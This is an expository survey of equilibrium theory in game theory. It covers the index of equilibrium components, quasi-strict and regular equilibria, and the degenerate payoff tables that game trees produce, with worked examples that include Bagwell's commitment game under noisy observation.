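The structure theorem says that the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria is homeomorphic to the space of games itself. However often it folds back over the space of games, it can be flattened out without tearing. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, gives a version in which the game stays fixed and only bonuses vary. Each pure strategy earns its player a bonus, which may be negative, whatever the opponent does. Let the vectors g and h list the bonuses of players 1 and 2. For an equilibrium (x, y) of the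 game with these bonuses, define

z = x + Ay + g and w = y + Bᵀx + h.

The vectors z and w determine x, y, g and h. In an equilibrium, x is the mixed strategy closest to z, because the payoffs Ay + g point from x towards z and no other mixed strategy earns more against y. Similarly, y is the mixed strategy closest to w. Subtraction then gives g and h. Each choice of z and w therefore gives exactly one combination of bonuses and equilibrium, so these combinations form a flat space.

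The equilibria of the original game are the points of this space at which both bonus vectors are zero. The index of such a point is +1 if the map from (z, w) to (g, h) preserves orientation nearby, and −1 if it reverses orientation. The index of a component is again the local degree of the map. Since x and Ay are bounded, g and h differ from z and w by bounded amounts, so the map has the same degree as the identity, which is +1. The indices of all components therefore add up to +1 in degenerate games too.

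### Agreement between the definitions

Ritzberger defined the index of a component in 1994 through dynamics, which are rules for how players adjust their strategies over time. Many maps and dynamics have the equilibria as their zeros, or rest points, so the index might have depended on which one he used. In *Uniqueness of the index for Nash equilibria of two-player games*, Wilson and Govindan (1997) proved that for two-player games, every map whose zeros are the equilibria gives the same index. For an equilibrium of a nondegenerate game, this is Shapley's index. In *On the indices of zeros of Nash fields*, Demichelis and Germano (2000) proved for any number of players that the index from dynamics equals the local degree from the structure theorem.

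The index therefore gives information about all reasonable dynamics at once. Von Schemde cites a 2003 result of Demichelis and Ritzberger that a component can be evolutionarily stable only if its index equals its Euler characteristic. For a shape made of flat pieces, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus edges plus faces, and so on. A segment has Euler characteristic 2 − 1 = 1, so the segment in the threat game, which has index 0, cannot be evolutionarily stable.

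The games in which players try to choose different numbers pass this test. With three numbers, the uniform equilibrium has k = 3 and the two determinants are equal, so its index is +1. Since the indices sum to +1, the ring has index 0. Its Euler characteristic is also 0, because it has six corners and six edges. With four numbers, the uniform equilibrium has index −1, so the cuboctahedron must have index 2, which equals its Euler characteristic, 12 − 24 + 14 = 2.

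### Computing the index by perturbation

A small change in payoffs changes the arrows on a curve or sphere around a component only slightly and cannot shrink any of them to zero, so the number of turns stays the same. So in every nondegenerate game close enough to the original, the indices of the equilibria near the component add up to the component's index, and we can compute that index from any such game.

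In the threat game, let player 2 earn 3 + ε instead of 3 at (T, l), where ε is small and positive. Then (T, l) is a strict equilibrium, which means that any player who deviates alone does worse. Its index is +1. Player 2 is indifferent between her columns if

(3 + ε)(1 − p) = 3(1 − p) + 2p,

that is, if p = ε/(2 + ε). Player 1 is still indifferent at q = 1/2, so there is a mixed equilibrium near the other end of the segment. The determinants of the payoff tables are 2 and 6 + 2ε, both positive, so its index is −1.

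If player 2 instead receives the bonus at (T, r), column r is strictly better than column l against both rows. She never plays l in equilibrium, and only (B, r) remains.

| Player 2's bonus | Equilibria near the segment | Sum of their indices | Index of (B, r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at (T, l) | one strict, one mixed | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 |
| at (T, r) | none | 0 | +1 |

A well-chosen perturbation can determine the indices of several components at once. In Bagwell's game, player 2's strategy lb prescribes her best response to each choice of player 1. If she receives a small bonus for playing lb, whatever player 1 does, lb becomes strictly better than her other strategies. Player 1's best response to lb is T, so (T, lb) is the only equilibrium of the perturbed game. The segment on which he chooses T therefore has index +1, and the segment on which he chooses B has index 0.

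**Duplicated strategies.** Suppose we add a copy of one of player 1's rows, or a new row whose payoffs to both players are the average payoffs of a mixture of old rows. The component grows, because player 1 can shift probability between the new row and the old ones, but its index stays the same. To show this, we perturb the enlarged game so that player 1 earns slightly less from the new row, and perturb the old payoffs by much smaller amounts to remove other ties. The new row is now strictly worse than the row or mixture it copies, so player 1 never plays it in equilibrium. The remaining equilibria are those of a perturbation of the original game, with the same blocks in Shapley's formula, so their indices have the same sum. The same argument applies to duplicate columns.

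*O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (2023) shows that, once duplicate strategies are allowed, the signs of nearby equilibria need only add up to the component's index. For any finite number of equilibria in the component, each assigned +1 or −1 so that the signs have this sum, one can add duplicate strategies so that some arbitrarily small perturbation has equilibria near the component that match this choice.

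### Larger games and the lex-index

Every equilibrium of the perturbed threat game was easy to find. Pahl notes that there is no general rule for how small a perturbation must be, or for finding all the equilibria it creates near a component. Missing one of them changes the sum of their indices. One could also subtract the indices of all other components from +1, but this requires knowing those components.

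Balthasar (2009), in *Geometry and equilibria in bimatrix games*, found a way to compute the index of a component in a bimatrix game without numerical perturbation. She assigns an integer, the lex-index, to each extreme equilibrium, and the component's index is the sum of the lex-indices of its extreme equilibria.

A symbolic perturbation, such as the lexicographic rule for the Lemke–Howson algorithm, can give such a sum. In the threat game, the sum is 0 whether column r or column l comes first. If r comes first, the equilibria near the two ends of the segment have indices +1 and −1, and if l comes first, there is no equilibrium near either end.

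### Which integers occur

In *Symmetry and p-stability* (2004), Govindan, von Schemde and von Stengel showed how to construct a bimatrix game with a component of any given index. Their construction, which von Schemde's thesis describes in detail, adds an outside option for player 2, an extra column called Out that gives each player a fixed payoff whatever player 1 does.

One way to obtain a negative index starts with a game in which each player has k ≥ 2 options. Both players earn 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Player 2 then gets an extra column, Out, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 a payoff of 9. The k pure equilibria in which the choices match are still strict, so each has index +1. The mixed equilibria of the original game disappear because they give player 2 at most 5, and she now prefers Out.

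The only other equilibria are those in which player 2 plays Out. Player 1 then earns 0 from every row, so he can play any mixture to which Out is a best response. Column j earns player 2 10xⱼ, so no row may have a probability above 9/10. These mixtures form a single convex component. Since all indices add up to +1, its index is 1 − k. Choosing k = 2, 3, 4, … gives every negative integer.

Positive indices require a game in which the outside option removes the right equilibria. Consider the following game before player 2 has the option:

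| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 13, 13 | 7, 12 | 1, 14 |
| row 2 | 12, 7 | 8, 8 | 2, 1 |
| row 3 | 14, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

It has three equilibria, in each of which both players use the same probabilities and earn the same payoff.

| Probabilities | Payoff to each player | Index |
|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 10 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 8 | +1 |
| (1/2, 1/12, 5/12) | 7.5 | +1 |

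An outside option worth 9 to player 2 removes the last two and leaves the first, so the component in which she plays Out must have index 2. Larger indices can be obtained by placing several copies of this table along the diagonal of a larger table, with payoffs of 0 everywhere else, and adding the same outside option. Each copy leaves one equilibrium of index −1. The outside option also removes equilibria that mix several copies, because they earn player 2 less than 8. With c copies, the component in which player 2 plays Out has index c + 1. The threat game has a component of index 0, and any game with a single equilibrium has one of index 1, so every integer occurs.

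If both players use all their strategies in an isolated equilibrium of a bimatrix game, the index of that equilibrium can only be +1 or −1. The indifference conditions are then linear, and a system of linear equations has an isolated solution only if its determinant is not zero. The index in this case is the sign of a nonzero determinant.

With three players, the indifference conditions contain products of probabilities, and an isolated solution may have determinant zero. Pahl analyses an example by E. Solan and O. N. Solan in which three players each choose a or b. In one equilibrium, all three choose each option with probability 1/2. Let x, y and z now denote how far the probabilities of a for players 2, 3 and 1 differ from 1/2. The indifference conditions are

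x − y + xy = 0, y − z + yz = 0, z − x + zx = 0.

The linear parts add up to zero, so the determinant is zero and gives no sign. Solving the second equation for y and the third for x, and substituting the results into the first, leaves

3z²/(1 − z²) = 0.

The left-hand side touches zero at z = 0 without changing sign, and the index is 0. Pahl confirms this with an algebraic formula that computes the size of the index from the polynomials without perturbation.

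Polynomials can also produce larger indices. The pair (u² − v², 2uv) is zero only at the origin, and its direction turns twice as (u, v) goes round the origin once. Expected payoffs in a game are more restricted than arbitrary polynomials because they never contain the square of a probability. Pahl nevertheless proves that, for every integer, some three-player game has an isolated equilibrium with that index where all players use all their strategies.

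## 1981–1999: Equilibria in which every best response is played

An equilibrium can leave a best response unplayed, as in Nash's "example of instability". An equilibrium is quasi-strict if every player gives positive probability to each of their pure best responses. Harsanyi (1973), in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*, named these equilibria "quasi-strong", but later authors dropped the term because Aumann had already used "strong equilibrium" for a different idea. In terms of P and Q, an equilibrium is quasi-strict exactly when each label occurs only once.

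Every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game is quasi-strict. Harsanyi proved for any number of players that almost all games have only quasi-strict equilibria.

He needed the property to show that the number of equilibria is generically odd. His proof replaces each player's payoff by

(1 − t) × (payoff in the game) + t × (sum of the logarithms of the player's own probabilities).

For t > 0, the logarithms force both players to use every strategy, and at t = 1 the only equilibrium is uniform mixing. As t falls to 0, the equilibria trace curves that end at equilibria of the original game. If a strategy is unused at the end of a curve and earns d less there than the strategies in use, its probability near the end is about t/d. This estimate does not apply to an unplayed best response, because d is then 0.

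### A tie without a continuum

The following game is Nash's sixth example with the options in reverse order, so that A = B = [[0, 0], [0, 1]].

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability of B and q the probability of R. Both players earn pq. If q is positive, player 1 must choose B, and if p is positive, player 2 must choose R, so the only equilibria are (T, L) and (B, R). The equilibrium (T, L) is isolated even though each player has an unplayed best response there, because if either player gives that response any probability, the other player's strategy is no longer a best response.

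Harsanyi's curves miss (T, L) altogether. With the logarithms added, player 1's equilibrium condition is

(1 − t)q = t/(1 − p) − t/p.

For t below 1, the left side is positive, so p exceeds 1/2. By symmetry, q also exceeds 1/2, so no curve can come near p = q = 0.

A degenerate game can have a single equilibrium. If player 1's payoff from T in the threat game falls to −1, row B strictly dominates T. The game is still degenerate because player 2's best responses tie against T, but they tie nowhere else, so the only equilibrium, (B, r), is quasi-strict.

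Conversely, a continuum of equilibria can include points at which every best response is played. In the threat game, every equilibrium in the segment is quasi-strict except the two end points.

The quasi-strict equilibria in every maximal Nash subset S × T are likewise either all the pairs away from its border or none at all. At a pair (x, y) away from the border, x has only the labels that all of S shares, and y has only those that all of T shares. If a label occurs twice at one such pair, it therefore occurs twice throughout S × T. At the border, x or y gains a label that the other already has, which creates an unplayed best response. Two maximal Nash subsets can therefore meet only at equilibria that are not quasi-strict, such as the corner where the two segments met in the game with A = B = [[1, 1], [1, 0]].

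### Strict complementarity

At an equilibrium with payoff u for player 1, every row i satisfies

xᵢ · (u − (Ay)ᵢ) = 0.

In equilibrium, each row is either unused or earns as much as the best row, so the product of its probability and its payoff shortfall is zero. In linear programming, the same condition holds for an optimal solution and its dual, and is called complementary slackness. Strict complementarity means that exactly one factor in each product is zero. An equilibrium of a bimatrix game is quasi-strict if this is true for both players. For games whose strategies are matrices instead of probability vectors, *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* expresses strict complementarity as the requirement that the ranks of the strategy and its slack matrix add up to the full dimension.

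A linear program that has an optimal solution also has a strictly complementary one, so every zero-sum game has a quasi-strict equilibrium. For each row, duality guarantees either an equilibrium strategy of player 1 that uses it, or an equilibrium strategy of player 2 against which it earns less than the game's value u. The same holds for each column, with the players' roles exchanged. Averaging each player's strategies from this list gives a quasi-strict equilibrium, because equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games are interchangeable and form convex sets. Fujimoto, Karunathilake and Ranade (2018), in *Bimatrix Games Have a Quasi-Strict Equilibrium*, trace the result to work by Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley that predates Harsanyi's definition, and remark that few textbooks include it.

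Brandt and Fischer (2008), in *On the Hardness and Existence of Quasi-Strict Equilibria*, add that all quasi-strict equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same supports. Suppose a quasi-strict equilibrium with column strategy y does not use row i. Then row i earns less than the game's value u against y. If another equilibrium used row i, interchangeability would make row i a best response to y, which is a contradiction. The common supports therefore contain exactly the strategies used in at least one equilibrium.

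They also compute such an equilibrium with a linear program. It maximizes ε subject to the usual equilibrium inequalities and the requirement that each pure strategy's probability plus its payoff shortfall be at least ε. In the zero-sum example from Nashpy, where player 1 may divide a probability of 1/2 between two identical rows in any way, the largest ε is 1/4, so the program selects the midpoint of the segment, which puts probability 1/4 on each row.

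### What "regular" means

Two definitions of a regular equilibrium circulate in this literature. Harsanyi's starts from equations. Number player 1's rows so that row 1 is in use, and write his equilibrium conditions as

x₁xᵢ((Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₁) = 0 for each other row i,

with similar equations for player 2, and with each player's probabilities summing to 1. An equilibrium is regular if the matrix of derivatives of this system has a nonzero determinant.

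*An equilibrium of a bimatrix game is regular in Harsanyi's sense exactly when it is isolated and quasi-strict.*

If row i is unused, every derivative of its equation is zero except possibly the one with respect to xᵢ, which equals x₁((Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₁). If row i is also a best response, this derivative is zero too, so the matrix has a row of zeros and its determinant is zero. A regular equilibrium is therefore quasi-strict. It is also isolated, because a nonzero determinant rules out other solutions nearby.

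For the converse, take an isolated quasi-strict equilibrium with k rows and l columns in use. The unused rows are strictly worse, so any small change to player 2's l probabilities that keeps the k rows tied gives another equilibrium. Since the equilibrium is isolated, no such change exists, so the k equations (k − 1 ties and the condition that the probabilities sum to 1) determine all l probabilities. Hence l ≤ k. Exchanging the players gives k ≤ l. Both systems are then square with a unique solution, so their determinants are nonzero and the equilibrium is regular.

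| Equilibrium | Isolated | Quasi-strict | Regular (Harsanyi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B, r) in the threat game | yes | yes | yes |
| (T, L) with A = B = [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | yes | no | no |
| inside the threat game's segment | no | yes | no |
| ends of that segment | no | no | no |

Van Damme (1981), in *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form*, showed that regular equilibria are also essential, perfect and proper. An equilibrium is essential if every nearby game has an equilibrium close to it. The other two conditions allow for small mistakes by the players. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) quotes his later judgment that regular equilibria have "all the robustness properties that one can reasonably expect equilibria to possess".

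Jansen's *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games*, also from 1981, uses "regular" for quasi-strict equilibria, whether or not they are isolated. It proves that every bimatrix game with a convex equilibrium set has a regular equilibrium. This would be false under Harsanyi's definition whenever the set is a segment. Jansen did not give a definition equivalent to Harsanyi's until 1987, in *Regular equilibrium points of bimatrix games*.

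The 1981 paper also proves that an isolated equilibrium is stable (roughly what van Damme calls essential) exactly when it is quasi-strict. The equilibrium (T, L) is not stable, because some arbitrarily small payoff changes remove it.

Combined with the index, this result explains how the oddness theorem changes when ties occur. An isolated equilibrium with an unplayed best response is unstable, so its index is 0. An isolated quasi-strict equilibrium has index +1 or −1. Since the indices sum to +1, every bimatrix game with finitely many equilibria has an odd number of quasi-strict ones, and therefore at least one, as Jansen's theorem states. In particular, a unique equilibrium is quasi-strict, and it remains unique after any small enough change of the payoffs.

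### Norde's theorem

Games in which both players always receive the same payoff are another easy case. One can start from an outcome with the highest payoff in the table and add strategies to the supports as long as every combination of strategies in use still gives that payoff. When no more can be added, each unused strategy gives a lower payoff against at least one strategy the opponent uses, so the equilibrium is quasi-strict. With A = B = [[1, 1], [1, 0]], starting from (T, L), one can add column R or row B, but not both. This game is symmetric between the players but has no symmetric quasi-strict equilibrium, because exactly one player mixes in each.

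None of these cases covers the following 3 × 3 game, which Norde (1999), in *Bimatrix games have quasi-strict equilibria*, used as an example.

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | −1, 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| row 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| row 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both players mix their first two options equally, every row and every column earns 1/2. This is an isolated equilibrium, and each player's third option is an unplayed best response. The remaining equilibria form a segment in which player 2 chooses column 3 and player 1 plays row 1 with probability a and row 3 with probability 1 − a, where a is between 0 and 1/2. Inside the segment, column 3 is player 2's only best response, and player 1 plays both of his best responses. All the quasi-strict equilibria of this game therefore lie on a continuum.

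In a paper received in 1995 and published in 1999, Norde proved that every bimatrix game has a quasi-strict equilibrium. His proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and seven lemmas. Fujimoto and colleagues looked for a proof short enough to teach, and the linear part of their proof shows the obstacle to using every best response.

Let (x, y) be an equilibrium with payoffs u and v, and let I and J be the sets of all best responses of players 1 and 2. Suppose player 1 has a strategy x′ that mixes over all of I and gives player 2 the payoff v from every column in J, and player 2 has a strategy y′ that mixes over all of J and gives player 1 the payoff u from every row in I. Then shifting a little weight from x to x′ and from y to y′ produces a quasi-strict equilibrium, because every best response is now played, the tied strategies stay tied, and the inferior ones stay inferior if the shift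 is small enough.

If x′ does not exist, Stiemke's theorem on linear inequalities implies that there are weights z for the columns in J, some possibly negative, such that after v is subtracted from player 2's payoffs, the weighted sum of the columns is at most zero in every row of I and negative in at least one. Since every column in J earns exactly v against x, x must give probability zero to each row with a negative sum. These rows are therefore best responses that player 1 does not play. In Norde's game, row 3 is such a row, because player 1 can make all three columns tie only by playing rows 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each.

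The proof then forces such strategies to have at least a small positive probability and applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a version of Brouwer's for set-valued maps. Forcing a strategy into use could create a fixed point that is not an equilibrium of the original game. *Corrigenda* (2019) corrects two errors in the first version but still excludes this possibility only by a brief appeal to the "dual structure" of the problem, so Norde's longer proof remains the firmer basis for the theorem.

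### Three players

A three-player game may have no quasi-strict equilibrium. Van Damme gave the first example, and Brandt and Fischer describe one in which Alice, Bob and Charlie each decide whether to raise a hand. Alice loses if exactly one hand goes up, Bob loses if exactly two do, and Charlie loses if all or none do. The loser gets 0 and the other two get 1.

In the only equilibrium, Alice raises her hand, Bob does not, and Charlie raises a hand with probability 1/2. One or two hands go up, so Charlie never loses. Alice and Bob each lose half the time, and each would lose just as often after switching, so both have a best response that they don't play.

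To see that there is no other equilibrium, let a, b and c be the probabilities that Alice, Bob and Charlie raise a hand. If all three mix, their indifference conditions are

1 − 2b − 2c + 3bc = 0, a + c = 3ac, a + b = 1.

Substituting a = 1 − b into the second condition gives 1 − b − 2c + 3bc = 0, and subtracting this from the first leaves b = 0, which contradicts the assumption that Bob mixes. The cases in which someone does not mix yield only the equilibrium above. Alice's equilibrium strategy is also a risky way to earn her expected 1/2, because she could guarantee that expected payoff, whatever the others did, by raising her hand half the time.

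This game also shows that Jansen's stability result depends on there being two players. Every nearby game has an equilibrium, which must lie close to the original one because the original game has no other. The original equilibrium is therefore stable without being quasi-strict. Kojima, Okada and Shindoh (1985), in *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games*, give a three-player game with two equilibria that are not quasi-strict, one of which still changes continuously, without splitting, under every small change of the payoffs. Uniqueness is also less robust with more than two players, since a small change can turn a game with one equilibrium into a game with several (*Is having a unique equilibrium robust?*, 2009).

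By Norde's theorem, every bimatrix game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, but finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and so PPAD-hard. Brandt and Fischer give a polynomial-time method that finds one in symmetric games with any number of players and two strategies per player.

For three-player games in general, they state that deciding whether a quasi-strict equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Their proof starts from the problem of finding k nodes of a graph that are all joined to one another. Players 1 and 2 each name a node or pass, and player 3 chooses between two payoff tables. A graph with k such nodes does yield a quasi-strict equilibrium, but with the payoffs they print, so does every other graph. One such equilibrium has player 2 always passing, player 1 using every option but passing most often, and player 3 mixing both tables equally. Players 1 and 3 then use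 all their options and earn 0 from each, and passing is player 2's only best response.

Their argument that the problem belongs to NP also has a gap. They guess an equilibrium and check it, but equilibria of three-player games can have irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions. The claim of NP-completeness therefore needs a different proof.

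## 1982–1995: Why game trees produce degenerate payoff tables

Harsanyi's theorem that almost all games have only quasi-strict equilibria assumes that each payoff in the table can vary independently. Games in which the players move in turn violate this assumption. Kreps and Wilson studied such games as trees in *Sequential Equilibria* (1982). Mas-Colell recounts, in *Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Payoffs for Bimatrix Games*, their objection that results about almost all tables help little with these games, because many combinations of strategies lead to the same end.

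### From a tree to a table

A game tree, or game in extensive form, starts at a single node. At each node where the game continues, a player chooses a move or chance selects one with fixed probabilities. Every path stops at an endpoint, which has a payoff for each player. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must choose the same move at all of them.

A pure strategy specifies a move at each of the player's information sets, including those that play never reaches. Each cell of the table contains the payoffs at the endpoint that the two strategies lead to, or the expected payoffs if chance also moves.

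*If a pure strategy of one player keeps play away from an information set where the other player has at least two moves, the game is degenerate, whatever the payoffs at the endpoints.*

To prove this, we take a pure best response to that strategy and change only the move at the information set in question. Play never reaches that set, so the payoffs stay the same. The strategy therefore has at least two pure best responses, but its support has size one. The threat game, in which player 1 can end play before player 2 moves, is the smallest tree of this kind.

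The number of ties grows quickly with the size of the tree. Suppose player 1 has k moves, and player 2 sees his move and then has l possible replies. The tree has kl endpoints. A pure strategy for player 2 specifies a reply to each of the k moves, so she has lᵏ pure strategies, and each endpoint fills lᵏ⁻¹ cells of the table. For k = 10 and l = 2, the tree has 20 endpoints and 40 payoffs, while the table has 1,024 columns and 20,480 payoffs. Player 2 has at least 512 best responses to each row.

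Pahl (2023), in *Polytope-form games and index/degree theories for extensive-form games*, notes that the space of table payoffs can have exponentially more dimensions than the space of endpoint payoffs. In this example, the tables that come from the tree form a 40-dimensional subspace of a 20,480-dimensional space. That subspace has volume zero, so a theorem about almost all tables may fail for every table in it.

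A player's own moves can also create duplicates. In an example from Pahl (2022), in *Strategic-Form Games and an Index Theory for Extensive-Form Games*, player 1 first chooses L or R. After L, player 2 chooses c or d, and the game ends. After R, player 1 chooses U or D and player 2 chooses l or r, neither knowing the other's choice. (The names of the later moves are simplified here.) Player 1's strategies LU and LD are identical in effect, because he never gets to choose between U and D once he has played L. Merging them leaves this table:

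| | cl | cr | dl | dr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 7, 11 | 7, 11 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| RU | 10, 15 | 1, 2 | 10, 15 | 1, 2 |
| RD | 2, 1 | 8, 6 | 2, 1 | 8, 6 |

The game is still degenerate after duplicate strategies are merged. No two columns are identical, but cl and cr tie against L, and cl and dl tie against RU.

Some of player 2's mixed strategies are also redundant. An equal mixture of cr and dl has the same effect as an equal mixture of cl and dr, since both play c with probability 1/2 after L and l with probability 1/2 after R. Only these two probabilities matter, so if we treat mixtures with the same effect as one strategy, player 2's set of mixed strategies flattens from a tetrahedron, with the four columns as its corners, into a square.

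### Finitely many outcomes

Pahl's example has infinitely many equilibria, but they differ mostly in what player 2 would do at moves that play does not reach.

| Player 1 | Probability of c after L | Probability of l after R | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | from 1/6 to 2/3 | 7, 11 |
| RU | any | 1 | 10, 15 |
| RD | any | 0 | 8, 6 |
| RU with probability 5/18, RD with 13/18 | at most 26/35 | 7/15 | 5.2, about 4.9 |

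Each row of the table describes one component, and none of the four is a single point. In the first row, for instance, let t be the probability of l. Player 1 would earn 1 + 9t from RU and 8 − 6t from RD, and neither exceeds the 7 he earns from L when t is between 1/6 and 2/3. A small change to the payoffs at the six endpoints changes the numbers in the table but leaves four components of the same form.

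The outcome of a pair of strategies is the probability distribution over endpoints that it produces. The example has four equilibrium outcomes, one for each component. The result of Kreps and Wilson explains why the number is finite:

*For a fixed finite tree with perfect recall, and for almost all payoffs at its endpoints, the Nash equilibria produce only finitely many outcomes.*

Perfect recall means players never forget their own earlier moves or what they knew when they made them. Govindan and Wilson (2001), in *Direct Proofs of Generic Finiteness of Nash Equilibrium Outcomes*, gave short proofs of this theorem and of the corresponding one for tables whose entries vary independently.

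Kohlberg and Mertens used the result in 1986 to conclude that, in a generic tree, all equilibria in a component have the same outcome. The outcome changes continuously with the strategies, so it cannot jump from one of finitely many outcomes to another along a path of equilibria. Both players' payoffs are therefore also constant on the component. The same reasoning applies to any theory that selects connected sets of equilibria instead of single ones. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025), for example, it implies that each solution of a generic tree has a single outcome.

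Without the condition on endpoint payoffs, a component can contain infinitely many outcomes. Suppose that in the threat game player 2 earns 2 after row B from either reply, instead of 0 from l and 2 from r, so that she is always indifferent between them. With q again the probability of r, player 1 chooses T if q is below 1/2 and B if q is above 1/2, and he may mix at q = 1/2. These equilibria form a single component with infinitely many outcomes, on which player 1's payoff ranges from 1 to 2 and player 2's from 2 to 3. The example requires two endpoints to give player 2 exactly the same payoff, whereas the tie at T in the original threat game requires no such equality.

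### When different endpoints share payoffs

Mas-Colell argues that Kreps and Wilson's objection also applies to their own theorem. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same final position, and the payoffs may depend only on that position. In that case, changing the payoffs at each endpoint separately is no more realistic than changing each cell of a table separately.

For two players, he proves that the number of equilibrium payoffs is still finite for almost all payoffs that respect such ties. The ties can be any linear equations between the entries of a table, but they must be the same for both players. The proof treats one pair of supports at a time, so we can assume that both players use all their strategies.

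Let u and v be the payoffs of players 1 and 2, and suppose that u is not 0. Player 1's indifference means that Ay = u in every entry, so w = y/u solves Aw = 1, with 1 in every entry on the right. Among all tables that satisfy the given ties, this equation has a solution either for almost every table or for almost none. Since B satisfies the same ties as A, the equation Bw = 1 almost always has a solution too. Player 2's indifference, Bᵀx = v, then gives

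1 = x₁ + … + xₘ = xᵀBw = v(w₁ + … + wₙ).

This determines v without reference to x, so v is the same in every equilibrium with these supports. Since v cannot be 0, the same argument with the players' roles exchanged determines u. If u is 0, then v must also be 0 by that argument. Each pair of supports therefore allows only one pair of payoffs.

The theorem does not extend to outcomes if different cells of a table can share outcomes arbitrarily. *On the generic finiteness of equilibrium outcome distributions in bimatrix game forms* (Kukushkin, Litan and Marhuenda, 2008) gives a two-player example in which equilibria produce a continuum of distributions over outcomes. This happens for an open set of payoffs, so small changes to the payoffs do not remove the continuum. The example is compatible with Mas-Colell's theorem because the distribution can vary while each player's expected payoff stays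 the same.

Govindan and McLennan (2001) had already found a counterexample, in *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms*, to the claim that games with three or more players generically have finitely many equilibrium outcome distributions. Mas-Colell credits McLennan with an example showing that the theorem about payoffs also fails with more than two players.

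### Bagwell's commitment game

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) asked whether moving first is still an advantage if the other player may misperceive the move. His example starts from a game in which both players choose at the same time.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| B | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Row B strictly dominates T, so the only equilibrium is (B, r), with a payoff of 4 for each player. In the commitment version, player 2 sees player 1's move before she replies, and we call her replies to B a and b instead of l and r. The table then has four columns:

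| | la | lb | ra | rb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| B | 6, 3 | 4, 4 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Backward induction solves the tree from its end. Player 2 prefers l after T and b after B, so player 1 compares 5 from T with 4 from B and chooses T. The result, (T, lb), is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that its strategies form an equilibrium in every part of the tree that is a game of its own. Economists call its outcome the Stackelberg outcome, after the model in which a firm commits to a quantity before its rival does. They call the outcome of (B, r) the Cournot outcome, after the model in which both firms choose at once. Being able to commit raises player 1's payoff from 4 to 5.

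The table has four extreme equilibria:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Reply at the unreached node | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | lb | b for certain | 5, 2 |
| T | la and lb, each with probability 1/2 | a or b, equally likely | 5, 2 |
| B | lb and rb, each with probability 1/2 | l or r, equally likely | 4, 4 |
| B | rb | r for certain | 4, 4 |

The first two equilibria are the end points of one component, and the last two are the end points of the other. On the first component, player 2 can play a after B up to half the time. On the second, she must play r after T at least half the time. No equilibrium on the second component is subgame perfect, because after T she gets 1 from r and 2 from l.

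The subgame-perfect equilibrium, found by backward induction, is therefore an end point of the first segment. It is not quasi-strict, because column la is a best response there but is not played.

### Observation with a one per cent error

Now suppose that player 2 sees the wrong move with probability 0.01. She knows this probability but not whether an error has occurred. Each cell becomes an average of two cells of the simultaneous game, with weights 0.99 and 0.01. Savani and von Stengel compute the new table:

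| | la | lb | ra | rb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 2 | 4.98, 1.99 | 3.02, 1.01 | 3, 1 |
| B | 6, 3 | 4.02, 3.99 | 5.98, 3.01 | 4, 4 |

Player 2 can now receive either signal whatever player 1 does, so her reply to each signal always matters. This removes the ties and makes the game nondegenerate.

To find the equilibria, let p be the probability that player 1 plays B. Player 2 earns 1 more from l than from r against T, and 1 more from r than from l against B, so she replies to whichever move is more likely given her signal. The probability that player 1 plays T and she sees B is 0.01(1 − p), and the probability that player 1 plays B and she sees B is 0.99p. These are equal at p = 0.01. The probabilities of the same two moves together with the signal T are 0.99(1 − p) and 0.01p, which are equal at p = 0.99. Her best response is therefore la for p below 0.01, lb between 0.01 and 0.99, and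 rb above 0.99.

Player 1's best responses to la, lb and rb are B, T and B. Only the last is consistent with the range of p in which player 2 uses that column, and it gives the equilibrium (B, rb). Any other equilibrium must have p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, where player 2 can mix. At p = 0.01, let s be the probability of la. Player 1 is indifferent if

4.98 + 0.02s = 4.02 + 1.98s,

which gives s = 24/49. A similar equation at p = 0.99 gives lb a probability of 25/49.

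| Probability of B | Player 2 | Payoffs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | la 24/49, lb 25/49 | 4.99, 2.01 | +1 |
| 0.99 | lb 25/49, rb 24/49 | 4.01, 3.97 | −1 |
| 1 | rb | 4, 4 | +1 |

The first equilibrium is all that remains of the component on which player 1 chose T. It is close to the end point where player 2 mixes la and lb equally. The subgame-perfect equilibrium (T, lb), at the other end, has disappeared because if player 1 is certain to play T, player 2 should treat the signal B as an error and answer it with a. Player 1 would then prefer to play B and earn 6. In the surviving equilibrium, he plays B just often enough that the signal B is as likely to be true as false.

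The component where player 1 chooses B leaves an equilibrium near each of its end points. The indices of these two equilibria sum to 0, which is the component's index, and the first component keeps its index of +1.

Small changes to the four endpoint payoffs of the original tree would not break up either segment. Computing an index by counting isolated equilibria therefore requires perturbing the table in ways that the tree does not allow. In a 2023 paper, Pahl develops formulas that use only changes to the endpoint payoffs, and proves that the resulting index equals the table's index.

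### Does noise destroy commitment?

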